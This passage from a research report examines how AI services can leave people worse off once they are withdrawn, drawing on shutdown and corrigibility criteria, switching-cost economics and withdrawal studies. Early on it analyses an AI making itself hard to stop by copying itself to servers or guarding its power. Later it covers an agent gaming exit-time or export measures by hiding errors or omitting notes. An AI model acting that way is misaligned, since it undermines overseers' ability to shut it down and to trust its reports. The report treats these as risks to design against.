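The estimate of x can also be wrong. If the AI's model of human behaviour overstates how well the clerks would manage alone, the AI will have little reason to help them prepare. The kind of AI failure the model assumes also matters. An abrupt stop discourages a private format more than an orderly exit does, and a ready replacement gives the AI less reason to protect the clerks' skills.

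A further problem arises if the AI can lower its own failure rate, w. The expression (1 − w)y + wx equals y − wd, so the AI can improve its score by reducing w as well as by narrowing the gap, d, and reducing w gains more when the gap is larger. With design B and w at 50 per cent, reducing w to 40 per cent gains 11.5 points. Improving the fallback would gain as much only if it raised x by 23. The AI might therefore make itself hard to stop, by copying itself to more servers or guarding its power supply, and leave the ledgers unreadable.

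The proposal avoids this incentive for the failures it adds, if the AI's model treats them as happening at a fixed rate regardless of what the AI does. But the model also contains real failures and real off switches, which the AI can affect, and Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to protect its own existence. If a designer let the AI learn the rate from experience to make it more realistic, the AI would again have a reason to reduce it.

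The remedy also has little direct effect on the pause button. Adding a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure to the earlier approximation raises the limit on p only from 10.1 to 10.2 per cent. The limit for the destroy button roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19 per cent, because an AI that expects to fail anyway has less future help to lose. Any large effect on the pause button has to come from the AI keeping the gap small beforehand.

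Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the AI plan for the chance that it will turn against people. This could do more to protect the switch itself, because such an AI should see some value in leaving people a way to stop its later self. They don't work out this suggestion either.

### Criteria that ask whether the switch works

Other formal work on shutdown mostly concerns whether people can turn the AI off, rather than what happens to them afterwards. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) call an agent safe if it reaches a shutdown state that it can't leave. They study whether an agent that does so in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. They prove that, for near-optimal agents, a small enough change adds less than one step to the limit on the expected time to shutdown. The result excludes agents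 that "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but that they can leave.

An entrenched bookkeeper fully satisfies this criterion if it eventually shuts down, even if it first resists for a while or manipulates the person. But the designer can choose which states count as safe. A firm could count only those in which the AI is off and the clerks can close the books within two weeks. The criterion would then take the disruption from shutdown into account, but only as a pass or a fail, and someone would have to find out whether the clerks could meet that deadline.

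Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives in a fixed order of priority:

1. wait for human approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a violation of an earlier objective. The paper proves that in a one-round game, the agent's best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone and send only true messages. For longer games, where the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, the paper gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation. This bound grows with the errors in learning and planning.

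The second objective measures whether a shutdown order would succeed. It would succeed for both designs A and B, so the objective doesn't distinguish them, although removing B leaves the firm much worse off. The fourth objective is a version of attainable utility preservation, and the designer can choose which abilities it covers, which could include the clerks' ability to close the books without the AI. But the penalty compares the situation just before and just after each action, so a skill that fades over five years would add almost nothing to the penalty on any one day.

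The paper also suggests making shutdown worth less as people lose control, so that a late shutdown scores worse than an early one. This represents the growing harm of switching the AI off, but the designer has to specify in advance how much each kind of action contributes to the loss of control, which requires knowing which actions cause entrenchment.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit implies the other. An agent can respect the off switch and still do harm, or disable it and do a great deal of good. Net benefit compares what happens with what would have happened if the AI had been shut down at the start, so it counts after-removal loss but lets earlier service offset it. Suppose an AI bookkeeper leaves a firm 60 points a year better off for ten years, and its removal then leaves the firm 50 points a year worse off for three.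 Ignoring discounting, the net benefit is 600 − 150 = 450, so the AI easily passes the net benefit test. But if the managers switch it off at the end of the tenth year, they still face three years of losses.

*Shutdown instructability* takes more account of what happens after shutdown. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt apply the term to an agent that meets three conditions. It is obedient, so it always shuts down on request. It ensures vigilance, meaning that the person requests shutdown whenever the expected value of letting the agent continue is negative. It is also cautious, which roughly means that shutting it down does no harm.

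Together, these conditions guarantee that the expected outcome is not negative. A vigilant person lets the agent continue only if the expected value of continuing is not negative. If the person asks the agent to stop, it obeys, and stopping does no harm. Without caution the guarantee fails, because a person could notice a fault in design B and switch it off, but still be left with ledgers that nobody can read. *Human Control* notes that even an agent meeting all three conditions might manipulate people in other ways.

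Caution comes close to a limit on after-removal loss, but this depends on what counts as zero. If zero is how the firm would have done had it never had the AI, caution rules out both A and B, since removing either leaves the firm below 100. It allows D and, as a penalty on entrenchment should, places no limit on how good the service can be. But it treats a loss of 10 as no more acceptable than a loss of 50, and doesn't distinguish avoidable losses from unavoidable ones. If zero is bankruptcy, both A and B may pass.

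Gunter and colleagues describe the condition as requiring that shutdown is never harmful, which would cover a shutdown in year five. Nayebi's version requires only that the expected value of shutting down at the start is not negative. On the first day the clerks still know how to do the books and the old ledgers are still readable, so A and B would both meet that requirement.

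## Market evidence: measuring and lowering switching costs

All of these models assume that somebody knows how people would manage without the AI. With a real product, it is easiest to observe that customers keep paying, but this doesn't show whether they are content or stuck. Economists have long tried to tell the two apart using purchase records.

### Lasting tastes and the effect of past choices

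People who bought a product last time are more likely to buy it this time. They may have a lasting taste for it, or the earlier purchase may have changed what they do next, for instance because they learned how the product works and would have to start again with another. The economist James Heckman called a real effect of the earlier purchase *structural* state dependence, and lasting tastes that look like such an effect *spurious* state dependence. Switching costs are one source of the structural kind.

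Suppose two AI bookkeepers, A and B, each serve half the shops in a town, and 82 per cent of shops choose the same one as last year. Either of two patterns could produce this figure. Half the shops may prefer A and half B, with each shop choosing its favourite nine years in ten, whatever it chose the year before. Or the shops may have no preference, and each repeats its last choice 82 per cent of the time.

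| | Shops have lasting tastes | Shops repeat their last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same bookkeeper as last year | 82% | 82% |
| Choose A after using A, then B | 50% | 18% |
| Choose A after using B, then A | 50% | 82% |

The renewal rate is the same in both cases, but the order of past choices matters only in the right-hand column. A researcher can therefore shuffle each customer's purchases into a random order and run the analysis again. Shuffling removes any real effect of the latest purchase but keeps the pattern created by lasting tastes. Temporary discounts also help separate the two, because if a shop switches from A to B for a discount and stays with B after it ends, its original taste can't be the reason.

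Real customers have lasting tastes and also react to their past choices, so economists estimate both at once. A typical model gives each product a score for each customer:

taste − β × price + γ × (1 if the customer bought it last time, otherwise 0) + chance.

The customer buys whichever product scores highest. Dividing γ by β converts the effect of the last purchase into dollars. If each extra dollar of price lowers a product's score by 0.2 (β) and having bought it last time raises the score by 0.6 (γ), a customer will pay up to $3 more to stay with it.

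Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia*, studied purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. A household's past purchases still affected what it bought after they allowed tastes to vary flexibly between households, and tastes that drifted over time didn't explain the effect. Of the three explanations they then compared, the data fitted loyalty, in which buying a brand makes people like it more. The data didn't fit search, in which people avoid the effort of looking at alternatives, or learning, in which people know how good their usual brand is but are unsure about the others.

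This is a little surprising, because switching margarine brands doesn't involve ending a contract or converting files. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026) cites evidence that brand loyalty can last for years and even persist after a long-distance move, which also suggests that habit matters more than any obstacle in the shop.

Loyalty of this kind complicates a penalty. A manager who has grown fond of an AI bookkeeper's reports would miss them, while a manager who never had the AI would not, so the fondness adds to the after-removal loss. Yet it seems harsh to blame the AI for that fondness unless it set out to cultivate it. Past choices would also matter if the AI got better at a firm's accounts as it learned about the firm. By estimating γ, a designer can learn that past use affects present choices, but not whether the effect is entrenchment.

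### How the estimates go wrong

If an analysis ignores state dependence (the effect of past choices on current ones), customers who stay after a price rise look as if they don't care about price. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* warns that regulators who make this mistake may underestimate how far firms can exploit inertia. The designer of an AI impact penalty could similarly mistake users' habit for a large benefit from the service.

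The opposite mistake is to treat lasting tastes as an effect of past purchases, often because researchers see only a few choices by each customer. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) analyses 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 households, about six each, which is too few to measure a household's tastes directly. According to *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021), the classic studies of brand choice dealt with this using random-effects models, which make assumptions about how tastes vary across the population. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* instead allows each household any taste for each drink, and estimates the effect of past purchases from conditions that should hold whatever those tastes are. This method makes fewer assumptions, but the scoring model must still be roughly right.

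Purchase records also tend to begin after a household has started buying, so the first recorded purchase reflects both its tastes and its earlier purchases. *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* (Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, 2019) shows that popular simple fixes for this problem can distort the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of as much as 2 to 2.5, even with fairly long records. An AI supplier has an advantage because its own records usually start on the day a customer signs up, but they won't show what the customer used before or how skilled the customer's clerks were.

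### Comparing new customers with existing ones

The cleanest evidence comes from people who have to make a new choice. Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied a large firm that replaced its menu of health plans and required employees to choose a new one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their existing plan, even though prices changed considerably. New recruits still had to choose, so their choices showed what people at the same firm picked at the new prices when they had no existing plan.

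People with different health needs have good reasons to choose different plans, so Handel's model also estimated each employee's likely medical costs and dislike of risk. LSE's *nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014) reports that the study covered 8,000 employees, and that people lost more than $2,000 a year by not adjusting their plans.

The comparison assumes that, after the model accounts for measurable differences, new and existing employees would have wanted similar plans. A designer could make the same comparison for AI bookkeepers, between the products chosen by firms new to the market and those that similar firms still use after five years. If most new customers choose a rival but hardly any existing customers switch to it, something other than general quality is probably keeping them. It might be an awkward file format or what the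 AI has learned about each firm.

Filling in a form isn't $2,000 worth of trouble, so many employees were probably not paying attention. If the firm cancelled their plan and made them choose again, they might lose an afternoon and end up $2,000 better off. The $2,000 is therefore not a good measure of what they would lose if they had to leave. Inertia measured from people who could leave but don't can greatly overstate that loss. A better test for an AI service is to make some customers choose again, offer them help moving, and see how many stay.

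Making it easier to leave doesn't always benefit everyone. In Handel's estimates, reducing inertia improved individual choices but left people worse off overall, because healthier employees moved to cheaper plans and pushed up the price of comprehensive cover for those who stayed. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* finds that eliminating inertia would bring a net gain on California's public insurance exchange, where four insurers dominate. It estimates that inertia costs equal 44 per cent of the average premium. Eliminating them would still worsen the sorting of healthy from sick, but it would also reduce the insurers' market power, so average premiums would fall by 13.2 per cent and the gain would be $902 per person per year.

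The California exchange also has risk adjustment, which compensates insurers for taking on sicker customers, and the estimated benefits are much smaller without it or without market power. AI services probably have a milder version of the problem. If light users left a flat-rate subscription, the price might rise for the heavy users who depended on it most. That is a reason to monitor the effects on remaining customers, but it hardly justifies using an unreadable file format to stop light users from leaving.

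### Moving a conversation to another AI

AI services make it possible to measure switching costs directly. Companies that build on language models pay by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. They have to send the whole conversation history with each new message. To avoid reprocessing that history each time, providers cache the results of earlier processing and charge much less for cached text.

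Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent identical histories to an existing provider, DeepSeek, which had them cached, and to a new one, Qwen, which did not. They repeated this 20 times at each of three lengths, with a unique marker in every sentence so that the new provider couldn't reuse cached text from an earlier round. The new provider charged 1,225 per cent more than the existing one at 10,000 tokens, 2,412 per cent more at 100,000 and 2,529 per cent more at 200,000.

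Lu and colleagues also sent the histories to the existing provider without a cache. The new provider was 44 to 47 per cent cheaper on that comparison, so customers may not be as locked in as the earlier figures suggest. In the table, the existing provider's price with a cache is set to 1, and the other prices are calculated from these percentages.

| Length of history in tokens | Existing provider, cached | Existing provider, not cached | New provider, not cached |
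|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 25 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 45 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 47 | 26 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the premium is the value of the existing provider's cache, not a penalty for moving. Their measurements support this. On a small model running on a laptop, using the cache reduced the computing needed to process a repeated text of about 65,000 tokens by a factor of 237, so a large discount for cached text can reflect work the provider avoids. The cache explains only part of the premium, because the new provider also splits the same text into 34 to 40 per cent more tokens and charges for them.

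Even so, a customer with a warm cache pays more when it moves. In this report's terms, the extra cost of the first message is a switching cost, because it would arise even if the two providers were equally good. The customer pays it only once, because the new provider then has the text in its own cache and charges an eighth of its normal rate for it. The cost is also hard to avoid, because a cache holds one model's intermediate calculations, which a different model couldn't use. This makes it useful dependence, but the amount is small. Processing the 200,000-token history at the new provider costs about three US cents at the paper's list price.

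A penalty based on the percentage would therefore treat a cost of three cents as a serious obstacle. It would also reward a price increase. If the existing provider doubled its price for cached text, the premium at 200,000 tokens would fall from about 2,500 to about 1,200 per cent, although leaving would cost the same and staying would cost more.

The waiting times divide in the same way. At 200,000 tokens, the existing provider took 1.5 seconds to begin its answer with a cache. The new one took 70.6 seconds without a cache and 41.4 seconds with one. So a customer who moved would wait 69 seconds longer for the first answer. Only about 29 of those seconds are a switching cost, because they would go away once the new provider had a cache. The other 40 would remain because the new provider is slower. The experiment didn't compare the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether the new provider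 was a good replacement in other respects.

### What is harder to move than text

The history in that experiment was ordinary text that the customer could send to anyone, but companies that use AI agents have to move things that are harder to transfer. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, the analyst Mike Gualtieri warns that different models may interpret the same instructions differently. His example is a pricing agent that cuts a price after a change of model and sells 10,000 items before anyone notices. Another analyst, Kjell Carlsson, says companies often aren't sure what they would need to move. He adds that AI tools are easy to start using, partly because suppliers subsidise them. These subsidies resemble the low introductory prices that economists expect from sellers whose customers face switching costs.

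Some of these switching costs are avoidable. Kimberly Bloomston, product chief at the software company 6sense, says a bank of tests turns a change of model from "a leap of faith into a regression test", meaning a routine check that what worked before still works. The company also minimizes the parts that are hardest to move, such as models trained further on its own data and instructions written around one model's quirks. This evidence comes from interviews with people who manage or advise on such systems, so it gives a good idea of where the difficulties lie but doesn't measure how long a move takes. The Pentagon contractor's estimate for certifying a replacement was a forecast, so it doesn't measure this either.

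*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) argues that an AI which keeps every past conversation gains power over a person who has forgotten most of them. If a user disputes a decision and the company quotes an old conversation, the user has no record to check the quote against. The paper is conceptual and reports no data, but it suggests that giving users access to the same records would help. If an AI keeps a firm's books, for example, the firm might hold the AI's notes on why it treated each odd transaction as it did, so that a new bookkeeper could continue the work.

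Market evidence doesn't yet show how much switching costs keep customers from leaving. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for the comparable OpenAI model. Anyone could also download R1 and run it themselves. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, reports that use of freely downloadable models rose sharply over the next 18 months, but use of closed models also kept growing. He thinks customers buy a whole service rather than just a model, and lists switching costs among the things that protect established firms, along with distribution, trust and the capacity to serve many users. We can't tell from total usage how much each factor matters, because customers who stayed with closed models may have been stuck or may have found them better, and a growing market also includes many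 people choosing for the first time.

Taboga reports that after another Chinese release, Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded the developer's capacity and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. A firm that has tested a move to a rival might therefore still be unable to switch if everyone else wants to move at the same time.

### Rules that make it easier to leave

Toll-free number portability is probably the clearest case of a rule removing a switching cost without changing the service. An American company that changed carriers used to lose its toll-free number, along with whatever it had spent advertising it. In 1993 the federal regulator made these numbers portable. The economist Brian Viard compared business phone contracts with and without toll-free service and found that those with it became relatively cheaper. Portability didn't make the calls any worse, so carriers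 had apparently been charging more because customers were locked in.

The result is encouraging for a penalty on switching costs, but a phone number is unusually easy to move because it is short and either works or doesn't. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, attempts something similar for cloud computing, where the material is much messier. As adopted, it limits the notice a customer must give to two months and normally allows 30 days for the move, or up to seven months if a provider can justify the delay. From January 2027, it bans switching charges. Providers must also let customers take their data, except for material that would expose the provider's trade secrets.

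For an AI bookkeeper, the ledgers would clearly belong on the customer's side of that exception, and the model's inner workings on the supplier's. The AI's accumulated notes about the firm could be harder to place. None of these rules limits how good the cloud service may be, so a supplier can comply fully and still keep its customers by serving them better.

Lu and colleagues propose that a new provider charge less for older text in a conversation history that a customer brings along. For a history of ten equal rounds, a discount of 10 per cent for each round of age would cut the charge for that history by about 35 per cent. The provider would need signed records to verify the text's age. No provider offers this discount, and three cents matters little to most customers, though a company moving thousands of long conversations might notice the difference.

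Banks have stricter duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and Shelby notes that it covers AI systems that support financial services. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the bank must have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan. It must identify alternatives and be able to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house without disrupting its business or harming the quality of its service to customers.

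If that last condition means that customers mustn't notice the change, it becomes harder to meet as the service improves. A bank could easily replace a mediocre AI, but it would have to find an equally good replacement for an excellent one. A penalty on the full loss from shutdown has the same problem. British rules partly avoid it because each firm sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption to an important service that it could accept, and this can stay the same when the AI gets better.

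### Keeping a service going without AI

Switching from one AI to another can satisfy all these rules. In *The Law of Stop*, which also surveys forty AI governance instruments, Perez argues that the law should go further. He finds that neither service continuity rules nor AI rules require an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. The continuity rules he cites for this are American. They cover hospitals, electricity grids and banks, and deal mainly with emergencies and recovery. The EU's AI Act says only that systems may achieve robustness through backups. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 lists switching to a backup or an earlier version among the measures officials should consider requiring, but an earlier version is still an AI.

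DORA complicates this picture but doesn't really change it, because a bank that brings a service in-house could give the work to people or run its own AI.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a defined minimum service when their AI is interrupted. A hospital would have to be able to decide which patients need treatment first, a bank to authorise payments, and a water company to keep the water running. He says the duty should not be to restore the service to its previous level. Regulators would set the minimum for each sector, and the authority that might order an AI to stop would need its own plan for working without it.

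A fixed minimum limits how low V_off, how well people can expect to do after the AI is gone, can be, but it doesn't restrict V_on. In the earlier bookkeeping example, removing design A left the firm at 90 and removing B left it at 50. A minimum of 80 would allow A and rule out B, and it would still allow A if A's service became twice as good. However, some institutions would have to keep people in practice at work the AI normally does. As the earlier calculation about clerks suggested, that may not be worth the money where a failure means a late invoice, but it is easier to defend for drinking water.

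Perez also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records where an AI agent can't alter them, and to practise restoring them. For individuals, he suggests a right to keep usable copies of their medical and financial records in a separate vault. This is a direct remedy for the unreadable ledgers, provided that "usable" means usable without the AI.

### Measurements that could feed a penalty

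A designer could turn these duties into measurements. *Exit time* is how long a firm takes to get its work back to an agreed standard after the AI stops. *Export completeness* is how much of what the firm needs is in the records it can take with it. A *fallback test* measures how well the firm copes with the AI turned off. A service doesn't score worse on these measures just because customers like it, but an agent penalized for poor scores could find ways to improve them without making it easier for firms to leave.

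If the standard for exit time is "as good as now", the agent can shorten it by providing a worse service, which is quicker to match. The standard therefore has to stay fixed, for example correct books within two weeks of the end of the month. The agent could also make a planned test go faster by translating every file and answering the new bookkeeper's questions, which it might not be available to do after a real fault, so some tests should begin with the AI already off.

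It also matters when the measurement of exit time starts. Shelby describes a credit-scoring model that answers every application on time while its decisions gradually get worse, because the applicants have changed. Monitoring for outages would miss this. A firm might take six months to notice that it should replace such a system, then two days to replace it. An agent that hid its errors would delay that discovery without changing the measured exit time, which would make the measure much less useful.

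The obvious measure of an export, the share of records it contains, is also the easiest to inflate. An agent could hand over every file and leave out the short note that explains how they fit together. Small omissions can matter a lot. When Lu and colleagues deleted any single early observation from synthetic transcripts of an agent's work, the success rate fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent or less. In a separate test on legal contracts, compressing text irrelevant to the question made almost no difference. A more informative test of an export would be whether an outside bookkeeper who has never used the AI can close a month's accounts with it. The bookkeeper should choose the month, because the agent might otherwise prepare that one with special care.

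Shelby argues that a fallback nobody has staffed or tested exists only on paper, and a test can be nearly as uninformative if everyone knows the date. The managers could hire two experienced temps for the week, or the AI could finish most of the accounts the night before. Unannounced tests, using the firm's normal staff and the separate copies of its records, would be harder to prepare for. They would also be disruptive, so a firm might reasonably limit them to a few days a year.

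Even honest results need interpreting before they affect an agent's reward. If managers' staffing decisions caused a poor result, penalising the AI would give it a reason to interfere in those decisions. Comparing products helps identify the cause. If firms of the same kind take six weeks to leave one AI bookkeeper and one week to leave another that does the job about as well, staffing is unlikely to explain all of the difference, and the designer has a reasonable estimate of how much of the delay was avoidable.

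## Experiments and cases: how people fare after an AI is withdrawn

A fallback test might show that a firm needs three weeks to close its books with its AI bookkeeper switched off. To interpret that result, we need to know how long similar firms take that never had an AI. If they take two weeks, the firm is worse off for having had the AI, but if they take four, it has kept some benefit from the AI after losing access to it.

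### What an experiment needs to compare

An experimenter could separate useful dependence from entrenchment by randomly assigning clerks to keep an AI, use it and then lose it, or never have it, and then giving them all the same work. Suppose the clerks who keep the AI get 90 per cent of entries right, those who lose it get 65 per cent, and those who never had it get 75 per cent. The service benefit is then 15 points (90 against 75), and the after-removal loss is 10 points (75 against 65).

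Researchers often lack a comparison group that never used the AI, so they compare people's results after withdrawal with their results from before they had it. This works if the skill would otherwise have stayed the same. Suppose a trainee scored 75 before she had the AI and 80 after losing it, but would have reached 85 by now without it. She appears to have gained 5 points, although she scores 5 points lower than she would have if she had never used the AI.

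Two additions to withdrawal experiments would help the designer of an impact penalty. Experimenters could give some participants a different version of the AI and then withdraw it, to see whether the same help could have come with a smaller loss. They could also keep testing for months after the withdrawal, because a test on the first morning measures the confusion of losing a familiar tool as well as any lasting loss of skill.

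### A chatbot that gives answers and one that gives hints

The trial closest to this design took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) ran four 90-minute maths sessions for nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, covering roughly 15 per cent of the term's curriculum. In each session the teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on a set of problems, then sat an exam on closely matching problems without books or laptops.

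Only the practice period differed between classes. The control group had only their notes and textbook. The other students also had one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base was a plain chatbot, while GPT Tutor had instructions to ask for the student's own attempt and give hints instead of the full solution. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. Their main analysis covers 839 students. The table gives the control group's average scores out of 100 and adds the estimated effect of each chatbot.

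| | Practice | Exam, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The after-removal loss, measured directly by the exam, was 5.4 points for GPT Base, or 17 per cent of the control group's score, and 0.4 points for GPT Tutor, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (the margin of error allows a loss of up to about 3 points). Nobody sat the exam with a chatbot, so the practice scores are the best guide to the service benefit. GPT Tutor helped more than GPT Base and left a much smaller loss, so most of the loss from GPT Base was avoidable.

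However, the two chatbots also differed in the information they were given. Teachers had given GPT Tutor the correct solution to every practice problem and a list of common mistakes, while GPT Base had to work out the answers. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 problems ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, so students may simply have learned its mistakes.

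The evidence points more towards copying. When GPT Base was prone to faulty reasoning on a practice problem, students did worse on that problem but not measurably worse on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors hurt their practice scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high school students should be able to spot bad arithmetic. Most students who used GPT Base asked it for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor increasingly asked for help or tried a solution first.

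The researchers' estimates also allow a fairer comparison, on problems that GPT Base always solved correctly. On these problems, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 points and GPT Tutor by 34. The corresponding exam scores would be 3.5 points below the control group's with GPT Base and 2.9 points above with GPT Tutor. Neither exam difference is distinguishable from zero, so the comparison is suggestive at best. But it matters for today's chatbots, which make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did. Students who copy from a more accurate chatbot get higher practice scores, but they still miss the practice of solving the problems themselves.

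GPT Tutor also took more work to provide, because teachers had to prepare material for each problem. The test for avoidable loss compares the benefit to users and does not count what the supplier spends. A company might reasonably object that someone would have to write the lessons for a bookkeeping AI that coached a firm's clerks.

The students misjudged how the tools had affected them. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A designer who relied on asking users to estimate how much they lose when an AI is withdrawn would have missed the problem.

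The main limitation is that the exam came straight after the practice, so we don't know whether the students caught up later. They were also still learning the material, whereas the clerks in the bookkeeping example knew their job before they handed it over. The trial is good evidence that an AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but it didn't measure how fast people lose a skill they already have.

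AI help can also leave people better off. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared maths help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors and no help, with 274 participants. The learning gain was 17 per cent with ChatGPT's help and 1.85 per cent with no help. If people keep such a gain when they work unaided, their after-removal loss is negative, as with the bookkeeper that teaches its users.

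### Doctors with and without an AI to spot polyps

Skilled professionals are a better test of forgetting. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems now mark possible polyps on the video. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

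Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

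A fall of this size matters to patients, but the comparison between examinations before and after the AI's arrival wasn't randomised. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the centres decided at random which later examinations would use AI. This should have kept doctors from saving the AI for difficult patients, but the patients seen before it arrived may still have differed from those seen after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, differences in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations for the fall.

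The mix of patients has a large effect on detection. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, whereas exposure to AI multiplied the odds by 0.69. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. They conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

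A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when the AI is withdrawn completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They expected the AI to improve detection and hoped the improvement would persist. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is easier to record than the share with an adenoma because it needs no laboratory analysis.

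| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than before they had the AI, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

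The result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a rate of about 23 to 31 per cent after the AI was removed, compared with 28 per cent at the start. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. The less experienced doctors may also have been improving with practice throughout, which could hide a loss, as with the trainee in the clerks example. No comparison group went without AI for the whole time.

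Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An earlier experiment found that doctors look over less of the screen when an AI is helping. If the Polish doctors carried that habit into examinations without AI, it might fade once the AI was permanently removed. In that case, doctors would perform worse for a few weeks or months after removal and then recover, and a penalty should count only the temporary decline.

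The Norwegian results suggest another explanation. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they paid it little attention. People who get nothing from a service have no reason to rely on it, so taking it away is a weak test of dependence. The Polish doctors were also experienced, but we can't say whether they relied on the AI more, because we have no comparable figure for how much it helped them.

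### When a working service disappears

Real withdrawals involve more people than trials do, but they rarely include a comparison group that never had the AI. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub, a code-sharing site, to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

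Programmers in the other countries still had ChatGPT, so the fall is a short-run effect of the shutdown. It can't show how much of the disruption came from losing ChatGPT's benefits and how much came from confusion. Lost skill is an unlikely cause, because ChatGPT was only four months old. The recovery is weak evidence of how programmers would have managed without ChatGPT, because use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time and some programmers had probably regained access.

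Service outages are shorter still. A user who expects the service back within hours may put work off until then, so work left undone during an outage doesn't show that the user couldn't have done it without the AI. An outage can show a firm which tasks stop at once, but the firm would need a longer interruption to learn whether its clerks could take them over.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. It restored the model for paying customers within days, after complaints, and removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Users had a newer model for the same tasks throughout. Many of the complaints were about the old model's warmth and personality, so the case is closer to the loyalty that economists find among margarine buyers than to a firm that can't read its own ledgers. The complaints don't show that anyone had become less able to do anything. But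 the distress of users attached to the model was real, and it may count as after-removal loss if they wouldn't have felt it had they never used the model.

The accounting firm that Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied is much closer to the bookkeeping example. For years its staff had used software that automated fixed-asset accounting, which records what a client's buildings and machines are worth as they age. When the firm dropped the software, the accountants found they no longer knew how to do the work properly. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which people who trusted the software paid less attention to the task, lost their skill at it and came to need the software more. Neither staff nor managers noticed the loss of skill while the software was running.

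The loss of skill was lasting, and the firm couldn't fix it just by waiting for staff to adjust. But this is only one firm, with no similar firm that never automated to compare it to. Managers may also be partly to blame, since they gave nobody a reason to stay in practice. Other suppliers sell accounting software, so a firm in this position can often replace the system without retraining everyone, as long as its records are in order.

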